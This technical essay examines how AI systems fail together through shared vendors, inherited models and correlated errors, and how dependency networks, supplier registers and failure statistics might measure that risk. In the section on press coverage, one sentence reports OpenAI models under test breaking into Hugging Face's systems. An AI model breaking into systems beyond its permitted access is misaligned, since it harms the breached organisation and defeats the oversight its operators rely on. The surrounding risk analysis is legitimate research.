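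The formula also assumes that agents outside the exposed fraction face no shared shock. If they have moved to a second vendor that has its own shocks, the floor for the worst 5% might not fall, as the vendor table shows. Reducing dependence on one model therefore doesn't always reduce shared risk, though it often does.

### Different models can still share a reaction

Agents may respond to one another as well as to a shock. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to each agent's own, which multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, the floor in the worked example doubles to 0.44 and the expected loss to 0.06. Without a shared shock, a large fleet has a higher average harm but no extra tail risk, because the agents' own harms still average out.

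The result changes if agents defer to one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet in which every agent runs a different model and other harm averages 0.15. They set λ to 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. Average harm is then 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in calm conditions and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 under stress. Average harm over the worst 5% of cases is 0.292, compared with an expected loss of 0.173, regardless of the number of agents.

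The model assumes that stress reaches all of these agents at once. This common cause acts through the agents' behaviour towards one another, so buying from different vendors would not remove it. Dividing the fleet into groups that face stress independently would gradually remove it as the number of groups grows. The gap between the tail and the expected loss falls from 0.12 with one group to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. Nagaraj and Lee note that this division may be impossible when the stress is a market-wide panic.

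The extra risk is also smaller than the risk from a shared model. If the other harm and the 3% probability stay the same, a shared shock of size 1 creates a gap of 0.57, nearly five times as large.

Nobody yet knows whether agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models played a trading game designed to study herding. The models followed their private information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for finance professionals. Models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, which suggests that deference depends partly on instructions. Repeating the game with tight deadlines or conflicting information would show whether deference also depends on stress.

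### Linking systems through what they share

A network can represent shared causes if it has two kinds of node, systems and suppliers, with links only between a system and a supplier it relies on. Caccioli and colleagues used a network of this form for banks and assets. Analysts often simplify it by removing the suppliers and linking any two systems that had one in common. If Rᵢₛ is 1 when system i relies on supplier s and 0 otherwise, the strength of the link between systems i and j is the number of suppliers they share:

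Wᵢⱼ = Σₛ RᵢₛRⱼₛ

For the four applications on one vendor, this simplification produces a complete graph, like the earlier co-movement network, so all four again tie on every centrality score. It also removes the vendor, the only node whose failure would take down the rest.

A network that links applications when they share a vendor can make different risks look the same. Three applications that all rely on one vendor form a triangle, and so do three applications if each pair shares a different vendor. One vendor's failure can affect all three applications in the first case but only two in the second.

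A high centrality score can also mislead. Suppose four applications use vendor A and four use vendor B, with one application in both groups. If sharing a vendor links two applications, that application has six links while the others have three, and it is the only one with any betweenness. But its failure harms none of the others. Its centrality is also the same whether it can run on either vendor, which may make it the safest application, or needs both, which may make it the most fragile.

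Some research assumes shared suppliers without observing them. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) studied 809 US financial institutions and concluded that banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled", which it defines partly as overlap between their AI vendors. But the network it estimates links banks of similar size, and it counts a bank as using generative AI if the bank's regulatory filings mention it. It found that a bank's profitability tended to be higher when similar banks had adopted AI, which isn't evidence that shared vendors make banks fail together.

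Keeping the suppliers in the network and scoring them directly avoids these problems. A vendor's degree is then the number of systems that rely on it, and simulating its removal can account for backups. These scores measure how much damage the vendor's failure would do, but not when it will happen. In Nagaraj and Lee's equation, the exposures aₖ show which systems rely on the shared model, and B is 1 when a shock occurs. The exposures are fixed, so a score calculated from them cannot predict when B will be 1.

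Such a score could change only if sharing among the systems changed. One way to track sharing is to calculate the chance that two randomly chosen systems use the same vendor. In a large fleet where each system has one vendor, this chance is the sum of the squared market shares. If three vendors' shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 80%, 10% and 10%, the chance rises from 0.38 to 0.66. Nagaraj and Lee include a concentration index like this among the quantities they would use to estimate tail risk, but they don't intend it to forecast which agent will fail or when.

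Rising concentration could make a failure more likely as well as more damaging. New customers might overload a vendor, for example. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that a widely shared model attracts attackers if the reward for an attack grows with the number of users and the cost does not. Either effect would raise the risk over months or years, but neither would let anyone predict the date of a failure.

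A software update is probably the best case for a timely signal. Suppose the four applications each run a different version of the vendor's model, and all move to the same new version on the same day. The number of applications that share a version jumps from one to four just as any new fault would appear. Nagaraj and Lee recommend testing the whole fleet again whenever a shared model changes version. The release date would be the warning, and centrality would show how many systems were at risk.

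An operator would need detailed records to notice such a change. Nagaraj and Lee propose a register of the model, prompts, tools and credentials that each agent relies on. If the register listed only vendors, the four applications would look the same before and after the update.

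## Can the dependencies among AI systems be read from records?

Records can reveal part of the dependency network. Press releases name suppliers, developers name the model they started from, and EU banks must list their technology contracts for supervisors. None of these records covers the whole chain from chip maker to application. They can help identify suppliers whose failure would do a lot of damage, but they are mostly too slow, or too affected by press coverage, to give warning of a failure.

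### A map built from news and press releases

The broadest of these maps is the network of organisations by Cen and colleagues. They began with 36 developers of large AI models, most of them companies. For each developer and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for the developer's name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". The searches returned at most 60 results per developer per month.

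A language model then read each page twice and listed every relationship it found between two organisations, with its type, direction and status. Cen and colleagues merged different names for the same organisation. They removed individual people, links that recorded only competition, and relationships that had ended. They also dropped organisations that appeared in fewer than three listed relationships, and counted repeated reports within a month as one link. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

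A single article could meet the minimum of three entries. The model read each page twice, so an article that mentions a company in two relationships could supply four.

Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, could not check four, and found one with the wrong status. That is one error in the 46 they could check, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 12%. They compared the article's title, both names, the type and the status with the source, but do not list direction as a field they checked. This kind of check also can't reveal relationships that the search missed.

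The direction of a dependency can be hard to assign even when the report of it is accurate. The dataset includes a supply link from OpenAI to Google Cloud because OpenAI offers its models there. Google Cloud's customers may rely on those models, but OpenAI also relies on Google Cloud to deliver them, so an outage at either company could affect the other. A link can also omit an intermediary. ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so an Azure outage could cut it off from them, but the dataset's link runs directly from OpenAI to ByteDance.

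### The most central company depends on the score

Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by several scores, first on all the main types of relationship and then on supply relationships alone. These organisations came first among the 15 with the most links:

| Score | All main relationships | Supply only |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Google | Google |
| Betweenness | Google | Google |
| PageRank | OpenAI | OpenAI |
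| Organisations within two steps downstream | NVIDIA | Google |

The leaders differ little on the last score. Across all the main relationships, OpenAI has 981 links and IBM has 379, but OpenAI reaches 1,569 organisations within two steps and IBM reaches 1,545. Google and Microsoft are such large hubs that a single link to either puts a company within two steps of hundreds of others.

The PageRank result is harder to interpret. PageRank passes scores along the arrows, so if the arrows pointed from supplier to user, it would give higher scores to organisations that receive a lot from others. That might explain why NVIDIA, which supplies chips to much of the industry, scores lower on supply links than Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

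To find out who is upstream, Cen and colleagues used SpringRank, which gives each organisation i a height sᵢ. It chooses the heights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)²

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the links from i to j, so suppliers tend to rank about one step above their customers. In the ranking by supply links, the chip manufacturer TSMC comes first, followed by other chip and data-centre companies such as Groq and Crusoe. Government agencies and business customers such as Uber are near the bottom.

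A supplier with few customers can rank high if it buys little from others, so a high rank does not mean that a supplier's failure would do much damage. The links also don't show how quickly a failure would affect customers. If TSMC stopped making chips, applications could keep running on existing ones, whereas a cloud outage can stop applications within seconds.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of starting companies also skews all their rankings. All 15 of the organisations with the most links are among those they searched for by name. They did not search for TSMC, so it could enter the network only through articles found by searching for other organisations. Its absence from the top 15 is therefore weak evidence about its importance.

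### More press coverage can look like more dependence

Each link's date shows only that someone reported the relationship that month, so the map may not reliably show whether a supplier became more central before it failed. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in all 48 months, presumably because journalists kept mentioning Microsoft's investment. A document from September 2026 produced a link for SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which took place that February.

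About 80% of the links rest on a single document, so whether a link appears often depends on one article. Suppose a vendor has the same 40 customers from 2023 to 2026, but the search finds reports about 10% of them in a typical month of 2023 and 30% in a typical month of 2026. The vendor's recorded degree would rise from 4 to 12.

Failures also attract coverage. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the dataset has 35 documents from 18 publishers about the incident. Such articles may also mention the companies' investors, customers and cloud suppliers, which adds links. Cen and colleagues leave links labelled as incidents out of their main rankings, but this would not remove the extra links. In quarterly data, the extra links would count towards the whole quarter, so centrality could seem to have risen before the incident that caused the coverage.

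Anyone using the map to track changes over time should at least compare the growth in a company's links with the growth in the number of documents about it. If both triple, the rise in centrality is probably due to increased coverage. Contract dates or usage records would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

### Is the supply chain becoming more concentrated?

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but one of their three measures points the other way. They calculated each company's share of the links and tracked three numbers from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all companies have equal shares, to 1, when one company has everything. The second is the share held by the top 10% of companies. The third is based on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

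HHI = Σᵢ sᵢ²

The reciprocal of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (1/HHI) is the number of equally large companies that would give the same index. It is 51 for the whole network, 28 for AI models, and 18 for computing and hardware, the most concentrated part. A larger value means less concentration, as the paper explains, yet the paper reports that all three measures "trend roughly upward" and treats this as evidence of growing concentration.

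All three can rise together, as in this example:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies with 20 links each | 4 | 10 |
| Small companies | 16 with 5 links each | 90 with 1 link each |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Share of the top 10% | 25% | 69% |
| 1/HHI | 12.8 | 20.6 |

The Gini coefficient and the top 10% share rise because many tiny companies have joined. But the number of large companies has also grown, and each one's share has fallen from 12.5% to 6.9%.

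HHI is the most relevant of the three for correlated failures because it is the same sum of squared shares that gave the chance of two randomly chosen systems having the same vendor. If Cen and colleagues describe their results correctly, this concentration fell. The claim would be right if they plotted HHI itself and mislabelled it. Either way, they calculated shares by counting reported relationships, and they note that shares based on revenue would probably show more concentration.

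### Records of which model came from which

Records on Hugging Face show dependencies between models rather than between organisations. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further, and many name the original in a tag. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to build family trees from the site's 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations.

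A family tree of models can help trace inherited faults. Each descendant has its own copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so it keeps working if the original's developer goes offline. But it may inherit a hidden flaw, and a later correction to the original would not fix the copy. Descendants can therefore fail together for a different reason than applications that call a vendor's model over the internet, which can all stop working when the vendor goes offline.

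A model's number of descendants is a poor guide to how much damage a flaw in it would do. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct descendants, but the most downloaded model was a small one that detects explicit images. A flaw in the detector could affect far more users, and model family trees don't include users.

Laufer and colleagues list several gaps. They could count only relationships that developers had declared. They treated different sizes of the same model as unrelated, although a developer may train them on much the same data. Closed models such as Claude and GPT are missing. About a third of the models have no model card, the page that describes a model, and a descendant's card is on average half as long as its parent's.

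*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used trained annotators to work out whether models were derived from others, sometimes by searching papers and code, because the hosting site's records were not enough.

Records of training data can create false links as well as miss real ones. The most common dataset name in Laufer and colleagues' data was "imagefolder", a generic label that Hugging Face's software uses for a folder of images. Two models that list it may therefore have no images in common. In a network that linked models by dataset name, this label would be the largest hub.

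Laufer and colleagues also found that "sibling" models within a family resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. They compared the models' descriptions, such as their licences and languages, not their answers, so the finding is not evidence that siblings make the same mistakes.

### Testing for ancestry that nobody declared

If a developer doesn't declare a model's parent, comparing weights may identify it. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights stay close to its parent's. Models trained from different random starting points don't have this similarity. The comparison requires access to both models' weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

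An alternative is to give two models the same prompts and check whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. This doesn't require access to the weights, but similar outputs can also come from shared training data or from training one model on the other's answers. These too could make both models fail together, but they call for different remedies.

When a test compares every pair of models, even a small error rate can make most of the links it finds false. Suppose there are 1,000 models, made up of 500 parents with one child each, and the test detects 90% of related pairs but also flags 1% of unrelated ones. It finds 450 true links and about 4,990 false ones, so only 8% of the links are real. For 90% to be real, the test could flag only about one unrelated pair in 10,000. False links may also cluster around models with very ordinary outputs, making those models look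 central.

### Software and tool inventories

Software inventories, often called software bills of materials, list the components of a program and their versions. If someone finds a flaw in a component, an operator can look up which programs use that component. For AI applications, an inventory could also list models, prompts, data sources and tools. An operator could then see that two applications from different vendors use the same tool to read documents.

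An inventory usually does not list what another company's service depends on. In the example of the four applications, each inventory could name the vendor's model but would probably not name the vendor's data centre. Some vendors also update a model without changing its name, and an inventory would not show the update.

Agents create a further difficulty because they can choose tools and call in other agents while they work, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out. An inventory made in advance can list the tools an agent is allowed to use, but only a log of its calls would show which ones it relied on. The log would also record the interaction network, which contracts and inventories miss.

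Reed and colleagues argue that no single company sees the whole AI supply chain, partly because suppliers keep information confidential. In a survey by UK regulators, only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For outside systems, 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's own assurances.

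The survey also found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms, up from 35% in 2024. The rise shows that firms increasingly depend on suppliers, but not whether they depend on the same ones, because the figure could be 53% even if each firm used a different supplier.

### Registers of suppliers to financial firms

Financial regulators can require firms to disclose links the firms would not otherwise publish. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The register records which business functions rely on each service. For critical functions, it also covers important subcontractors and how easily the firm could replace the supplier.

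Supervisors can combine these registers into a network of firms and suppliers that shows which suppliers the firms share. Information about replacements would also help them simulate a supplier's failure instead of just counting its customers. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities designated 19 critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

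The registers cover only the financial sector, and they may omit suppliers several steps up the chain. For example, a bank might buy a customer-service tool from a software company that uses Anthropic's model on Amazon's cloud. If the bank does not consider the tool critical, its register may name only the software company. Supervisors collect the registers yearly, so a fleet of AI systems could move to a new model and fail months before the next collection.

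Under the UK's separate regime, the Treasury designates critical suppliers after consulting them, the Bank of England and two other regulators, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026). Reed and colleagues describe the legal test as whether a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A supplier can meet this test of potential damage without being any more likely to fail.

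The first four companies the Treasury designated as critical third parties, from 13 July 2026, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Regulators oversee only the critical services these companies provide to the financial sector.

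None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models, although Google and Microsoft develop models as well as run clouds. Reed and colleagues had expected the UK to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may need to designate specific AI firms. Until it does, UK regulators can directly oversee the cloud on which a model runs, but a faulty update to the model may fall outside the regime.

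### Estimating the links that nobody recorded

Bank regulators often know how much each bank lends and borrows in total, but not who lends to whom. Regulators could face the same problem with AI if they knew each firm's total spending on AI and each vendor's total sales, but not which firms buy from which vendors.

The standard method, maximum entropy, spreads the amounts as evenly as the totals allow. If firm i spends sᵢ, vendor j sells rⱼ, and total sales are T, it estimates that firm i spends this much with vendor j:

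xᵢⱼ = sᵢrⱼ / T

Suppose ten firms each spend £1 million on AI services, and vendors A and B each sell them £5 million. Maximum entropy estimates that each firm spends £1 million × 5/10, or £500,000, with each vendor. If five firms actually use only A and five use only B, an outage at A would leave five firms with no AI services, but a regulator using the estimate might expect all ten to keep half of theirs. Maximum entropy tends to create too many links and make dependence look more diversified than it is.

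Another method, minimum density, looks for the fewest links that fit the totals. Here it would correctly give each firm one vendor, but there are 252 ways to choose which five firms use A. It would also be wrong if the firms used both vendors. A third approach, which Bardoscia and colleagues used for European banks, generates many networks that fit the totals and calculates the damage in each. This gives a range of possible damage, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate.

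None of these methods can detect a change that leaves the totals the same. If all ten firms went from using one vendor to dividing their spending equally between the two, each vendor would still sell £5 million and every estimate would stay the same. This is a serious weakness for early warning. The early signal in the Dutch interbank data disappeared when the network was reconstructed.

### How missing links distort centrality

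Ranking vendors by degree, meaning their number of customers, can still work if the records miss links at random. Suppose vendor A has 100 customers and vendor B has 80, and each customer has a 20% chance of appearing in the records. On average, the records show 20 customers for A and 16 for B, and they show more for B only about one time in five. But if A's customers are secretive and the records include 10% of them, against 30% of B's, the averages are 10 and 24. B will then almost always look more important, and collecting more records of the same kind won't correct the error.

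Measures that follow dependencies through several steps can be much more sensitive to missing links. In the earlier example of two suppliers in one data centre, the data centre's failure takes down all four applications, even though each can run on either supplier. If the records omit the link between the data centre and the second supplier, the data centre's degree drops only from 2 to 1, but a simulation would predict that its failure takes down one supplier and no applications.

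A regulator with limited time should therefore first check what backup suppliers share, such as data centres, cloud providers and base models. If the records omit one of these shared dependencies, the regulator can overlook the failure of a whole fleet, whereas an omitted customer usually affects only one system.

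## Can dependencies be inferred from failures, as stock networks are inferred from prices?

Nobody observes the links in a stock network directly. Haluszczynski and colleagues inferred JPMorgan's links from share returns, and an analyst could infer links between AI systems from their failures in the same way, but the data are much poorer. Failures can show that two systems have the same weaknesses, and occasionally they point to a connection that nobody had declared. They are seldom numerous enough to show a link getting stronger, which a warning would need.

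### What share prices have that failures lack

A share return is a number, so even a quiet day adds information. Every stock has a return for every trading day, on the same clock. Prices also reflect what investors expect, so a bank's shares can fall months before the bank fails. Data on AI systems have some of these properties but never all of them:

| | Share returns | Outages | Answers to a shared test | Failures in everyday use |
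|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, not just yes or no | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Seldom |
| How often new data arrive | Daily | A few events a year | Whenever someone runs the test | Rarely, and often unnoticed |
| What makes two systems comparable | Same day | Same hour | Same question | Often nothing, as they do different work |
| Reflects expectations | Yes | No | No | No |

Most research on AI uses shared tests, where questions replace trading days. Two models are linked if they tend to fail on the same questions. One run of the test therefore gives a single network, which cannot show whether the links are changing.

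Lenders face the same choice when they estimate how closely borrowers' fortunes are linked, because they can use either share prices or past defaults. Düllmann, Küll and Kunisch (2008), in *Estimating asset correlations from stock prices or default rates*, compared the two methods on data simulated from a model like Vasicek's, with a known correlation of 0.25 and a 1.2% yearly chance of default. Ten years of defaults among 5,000 borrowers gave a typical error of 0.08, and the estimates were too low on average. Two years of weekly share prices for only 50 companies gave a typical error of 0.03, which was smaller than the error from even 40 years of defaults.

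The simulation favors prices because it assumes that the same hidden company values drive both prices and defaults. Düllmann and colleagues cite research on real companies that found only a weak link between estimates from prices and estimates from defaults. Prices may give precise estimates of something slightly different from failure. The same doubt applies to any measure used in place of AI failures.

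### How alike are models' mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%.

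They then used a regression to see which pairs agreed most. These are the increases in agreement, in percentage points, compared with two models of average accuracy that have nothing listed in common:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer. A list of vendors would therefore have been a poor guide to which models make the same mistakes. Together, the listed features explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

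Shared failures can suggest a dependency that isn't publicly documented. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A match that close is hard to explain without some common origin, but they did not establish one, and most pairs are far less clear.

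More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses, for 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models in the study, pairs from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

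Both studies suggest that capable models from different companies are alike outside financial markets, at least on tests with fixed answers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models' forecasting errors. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models seemed likely to have seen in training made almost no difference, with a mean of 0.78. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, which makes the models look very alike. But the human range comes from other research, and subtracting the same outcome from every forecast raises all such correlations.

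The choice of test can change how strongly two models appear to be linked. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured errors on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. The forecasting study found a correlation of 0.74 between the same pair. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but a network based on the forecasting study would show a strong link between Claude and Gemini, while one based on the 62 tasks would show almost none.

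### How many independent systems is a fleet worth?

A correlation is easier to interpret as an effective number of independent systems. Suppose n systems have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent systems would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

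Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against one another on which of two answers was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. With more copies, this number approaches 1 / 0.70, or about 1.43, so adding them hardly helps. In the experiment, the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 from 5 agents to 40. The ten-agent market was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for one agent alone.

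Copies of four different small models had an average correlation of 0.40 across models, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Better models don't necessarily raise that number. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine well-known models from seven families were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

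Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity between copies of one model to preference training, in which developers train a model on people's choices between two answers. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at the smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 at the larger. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three different small models a related kind of training, the average correlation in the group fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. So preference training may make copies of one model more alike without doing the same for different models.

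The effective number describes the variance of an average, and a high one does not guarantee good decisions. Hossain and colleagues' group of 11 leading and small models had an effective number of 3.8, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time because each model was more accurate.

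You also can't tell from a co-movement network how often all the systems fail at once. Suppose three systems each fail on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and each pair fails together on 40, which gives every pair a correlation of 0.33. All three systems might fail together on the same 40 tasks, or each pair might share a different 40, with no task on which all three fail. The co-movement network is the same triangle in both cases.

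Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of systems cannot determine how often three or more all fail. All 67 language models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while Vasicek's one-factor model, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicted 2.1%. This gap was absent for two language models and grew as more were added. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every good model seem to fail. An operator who needs to know how often several systems fail together should count those failures directly.

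### Hard questions can look like shared parts

Systems with nothing in common will still fail together if some tasks are hard for all of them. Software engineers learned this when they hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that in 1986 Knight and Leveson tested independently written versions, which failed on the same inputs significantly more often than if their failures had been independent. Later work traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault.

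A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10% of tasks are hard and two unrelated systems each fail on half of them, while each fails on 1% of the easy tasks. On any given task, one system's failure makes the other's no more likely. Overall, each fails on

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%

of tasks, and both fail on

0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 2.5%

If the systems failed independently, they would fail together 0.35% of the time. They fail together about seven times as often as that, and the correlation between their failures is 0.39. An analyst who did not know which tasks were hard might conclude that the systems shared a supplier.

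Whether to adjust for task difficulty depends on the purpose. An operator who wants to know how often the whole fleet will fail needs the raw correlation, because a task too hard for every system still causes a joint failure. An operator deciding whether to change vendors needs to know how much switching would reduce the correlation, which requires removing the effect of difficulty.

The usual tool is a model from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that system j gets question i right is

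N(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where N is the normal probability in Vasicek's formula. The system's ability is θⱼ, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Given these numbers, the model assumes that systems succeed or fail independently. Any correlation left over is excess agreement.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this to the same kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used. Allowing questions to differ in difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation between models on Helm, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

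Jo and colleagues show that failures the method attributes to difficulty may still come from dependence between models. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so difficulty is estimated from the same failures it is used to explain. Suppose the data contain only ten copies of one model, which all get 900 questions right and the same 100 wrong. The method would rate those 100 questions as impossible and find no excess agreement. If we add ten unrelated models that get half of the 100 right, the questions no longer look impossible, and difficulty alone no longer explains the copies' identical failures.

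Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models looked independent of one another when the analysis included only them, but correlated once it included models from other companies. In a separate test, the same happened with 40 versions of a simple prediction method trained on income data. The method is therefore least able to detect a common weakness when almost every model has it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, trying several, and including a varied set of models.

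Partial correlation is a simpler correction with the same weakness. It removes what a third quantity z, such as the average error of the other models, predicts about both systems:

(rᵢⱼ − rᵢ_z rⱼ_z) / √((1 − rᵢ_z²)(1 − rⱼ_z²))

If two systems have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.6 each with the average, their partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.22. That would be a fair estimate of the link specific to the pair if the average reflected only difficulty. But if most of the other systems were built on the same base model as these two, controlling for the average would also remove the dependency the analyst was looking for.

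Measuring difficulty from outside the group of models avoids the circularity. Kohli used questions that 100 people had each answered, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of difficulty. The nine models' majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been. Dividing the questions into three levels of difficulty explained 7% of that shortfall. With ten levels, difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of it across the datasets. This is good evidence that ordinary difficulty doesn't explain the whole shortfall, although the questions that confuse language models may not be the ones that divide people.

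Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the errors of the small open-weight models. Adjusting for this barely changed the average correlation between leading models on the main dataset, from 0.465 to 0.467. But the small models' errors were almost uncorrelated with the leading models' errors, so the adjustment could hardly have changed the result, whatever the true cause of the correlation between leading models.

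Difficulty and common causes also overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists ambiguous specifications and similar reasoning by the programmers among the reasons for coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Every model may fail a question because the question is inherently hard, or because they all learned the same misconception from the same web pages, and we cannot tell which from the failures alone.

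The test itself can also create apparent links between errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that a model's errors on different questions seemed related when the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The pattern disappeared when answers were drawn independently. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model. If two models both favor option C, their errors could easily be mistaken for evidence of common ancestry.

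### Three joint failures or four?

An analyst who had solved all these problems could tell whether a link between two stocks was getting stronger. By the approximation used earlier, a correlation of 0.3 from 1,000 daily returns has a standard error of about 0.03. A rise to 0.4 over the next 1,000 days would be about two and a half times the standard error of the difference.

AI systems that are good enough to use may fail very rarely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two systems with failure rates p₁ and p₂ both fail:

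p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each fails once in 1,000 tasks and r is 0.3, the chance is

0.000001 + 0.3 × 0.000999 = 0.0003

Over 10,000 tasks, each system fails about 10 times and they fail together about 3 times. If r rises to 0.4, they fail together about 4 times.

One extra joint failure can't be distinguished from chance. If r had not changed, 35% of such samples would have four or more joint failures. If r had risen to 0.4, 43% would still have three or fewer. The standard error of the correlation is about 0.13, more than four times as large as for the stocks. To match the stocks' precision, the analyst would need over 200,000 tasks before the change and as many again after it.

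The same data are much better at showing that a link exists. Two independent systems would fail together an average of 0.01 times in 10,000 tasks, so even one joint failure is evidence of a link if the pair was chosen in advance. It is weaker evidence in a search through many pairs, because about 49 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 independent systems would fail together at least once by chance. About a fifth of the pairs with a true correlation of 0.3 would have one joint failure or none. Building a minimum spanning tree from such data would mean choosing among thousands of pairs tied at zero, so many of the tree's links, and perhaps its hubs, would be arbitrary.

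Correlations between rare failures also depend on how often each system fails. Suppose one system fails on 0.1% of tasks and another on 1%, and the second fails every time the first does. The correlation is only 0.31, the highest that these failure rates allow. An analyst might read this as a moderate link, even though the second system would be useless as a backup for the first. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide the correlation by its maximum, which gives 1 in this case.

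The correlation between failures also depends on how often the systems fail, which is the counterpart of the volatility objection in finance. Suppose that two systems each fail when a hidden score falls below a threshold, as borrowers do in Vasicek's model, and that the correlation between the scores is 0.5. If each system fails on 10% of tasks, the correlation between their failures is 0.25. If both improve and fail on only 1%, it drops to 0.12, although the correlation between the scores has not changed. In a fleet that was getting worse, correlations would rise only because failures had become more common, and an operator would learn as much by watching the failure rate.

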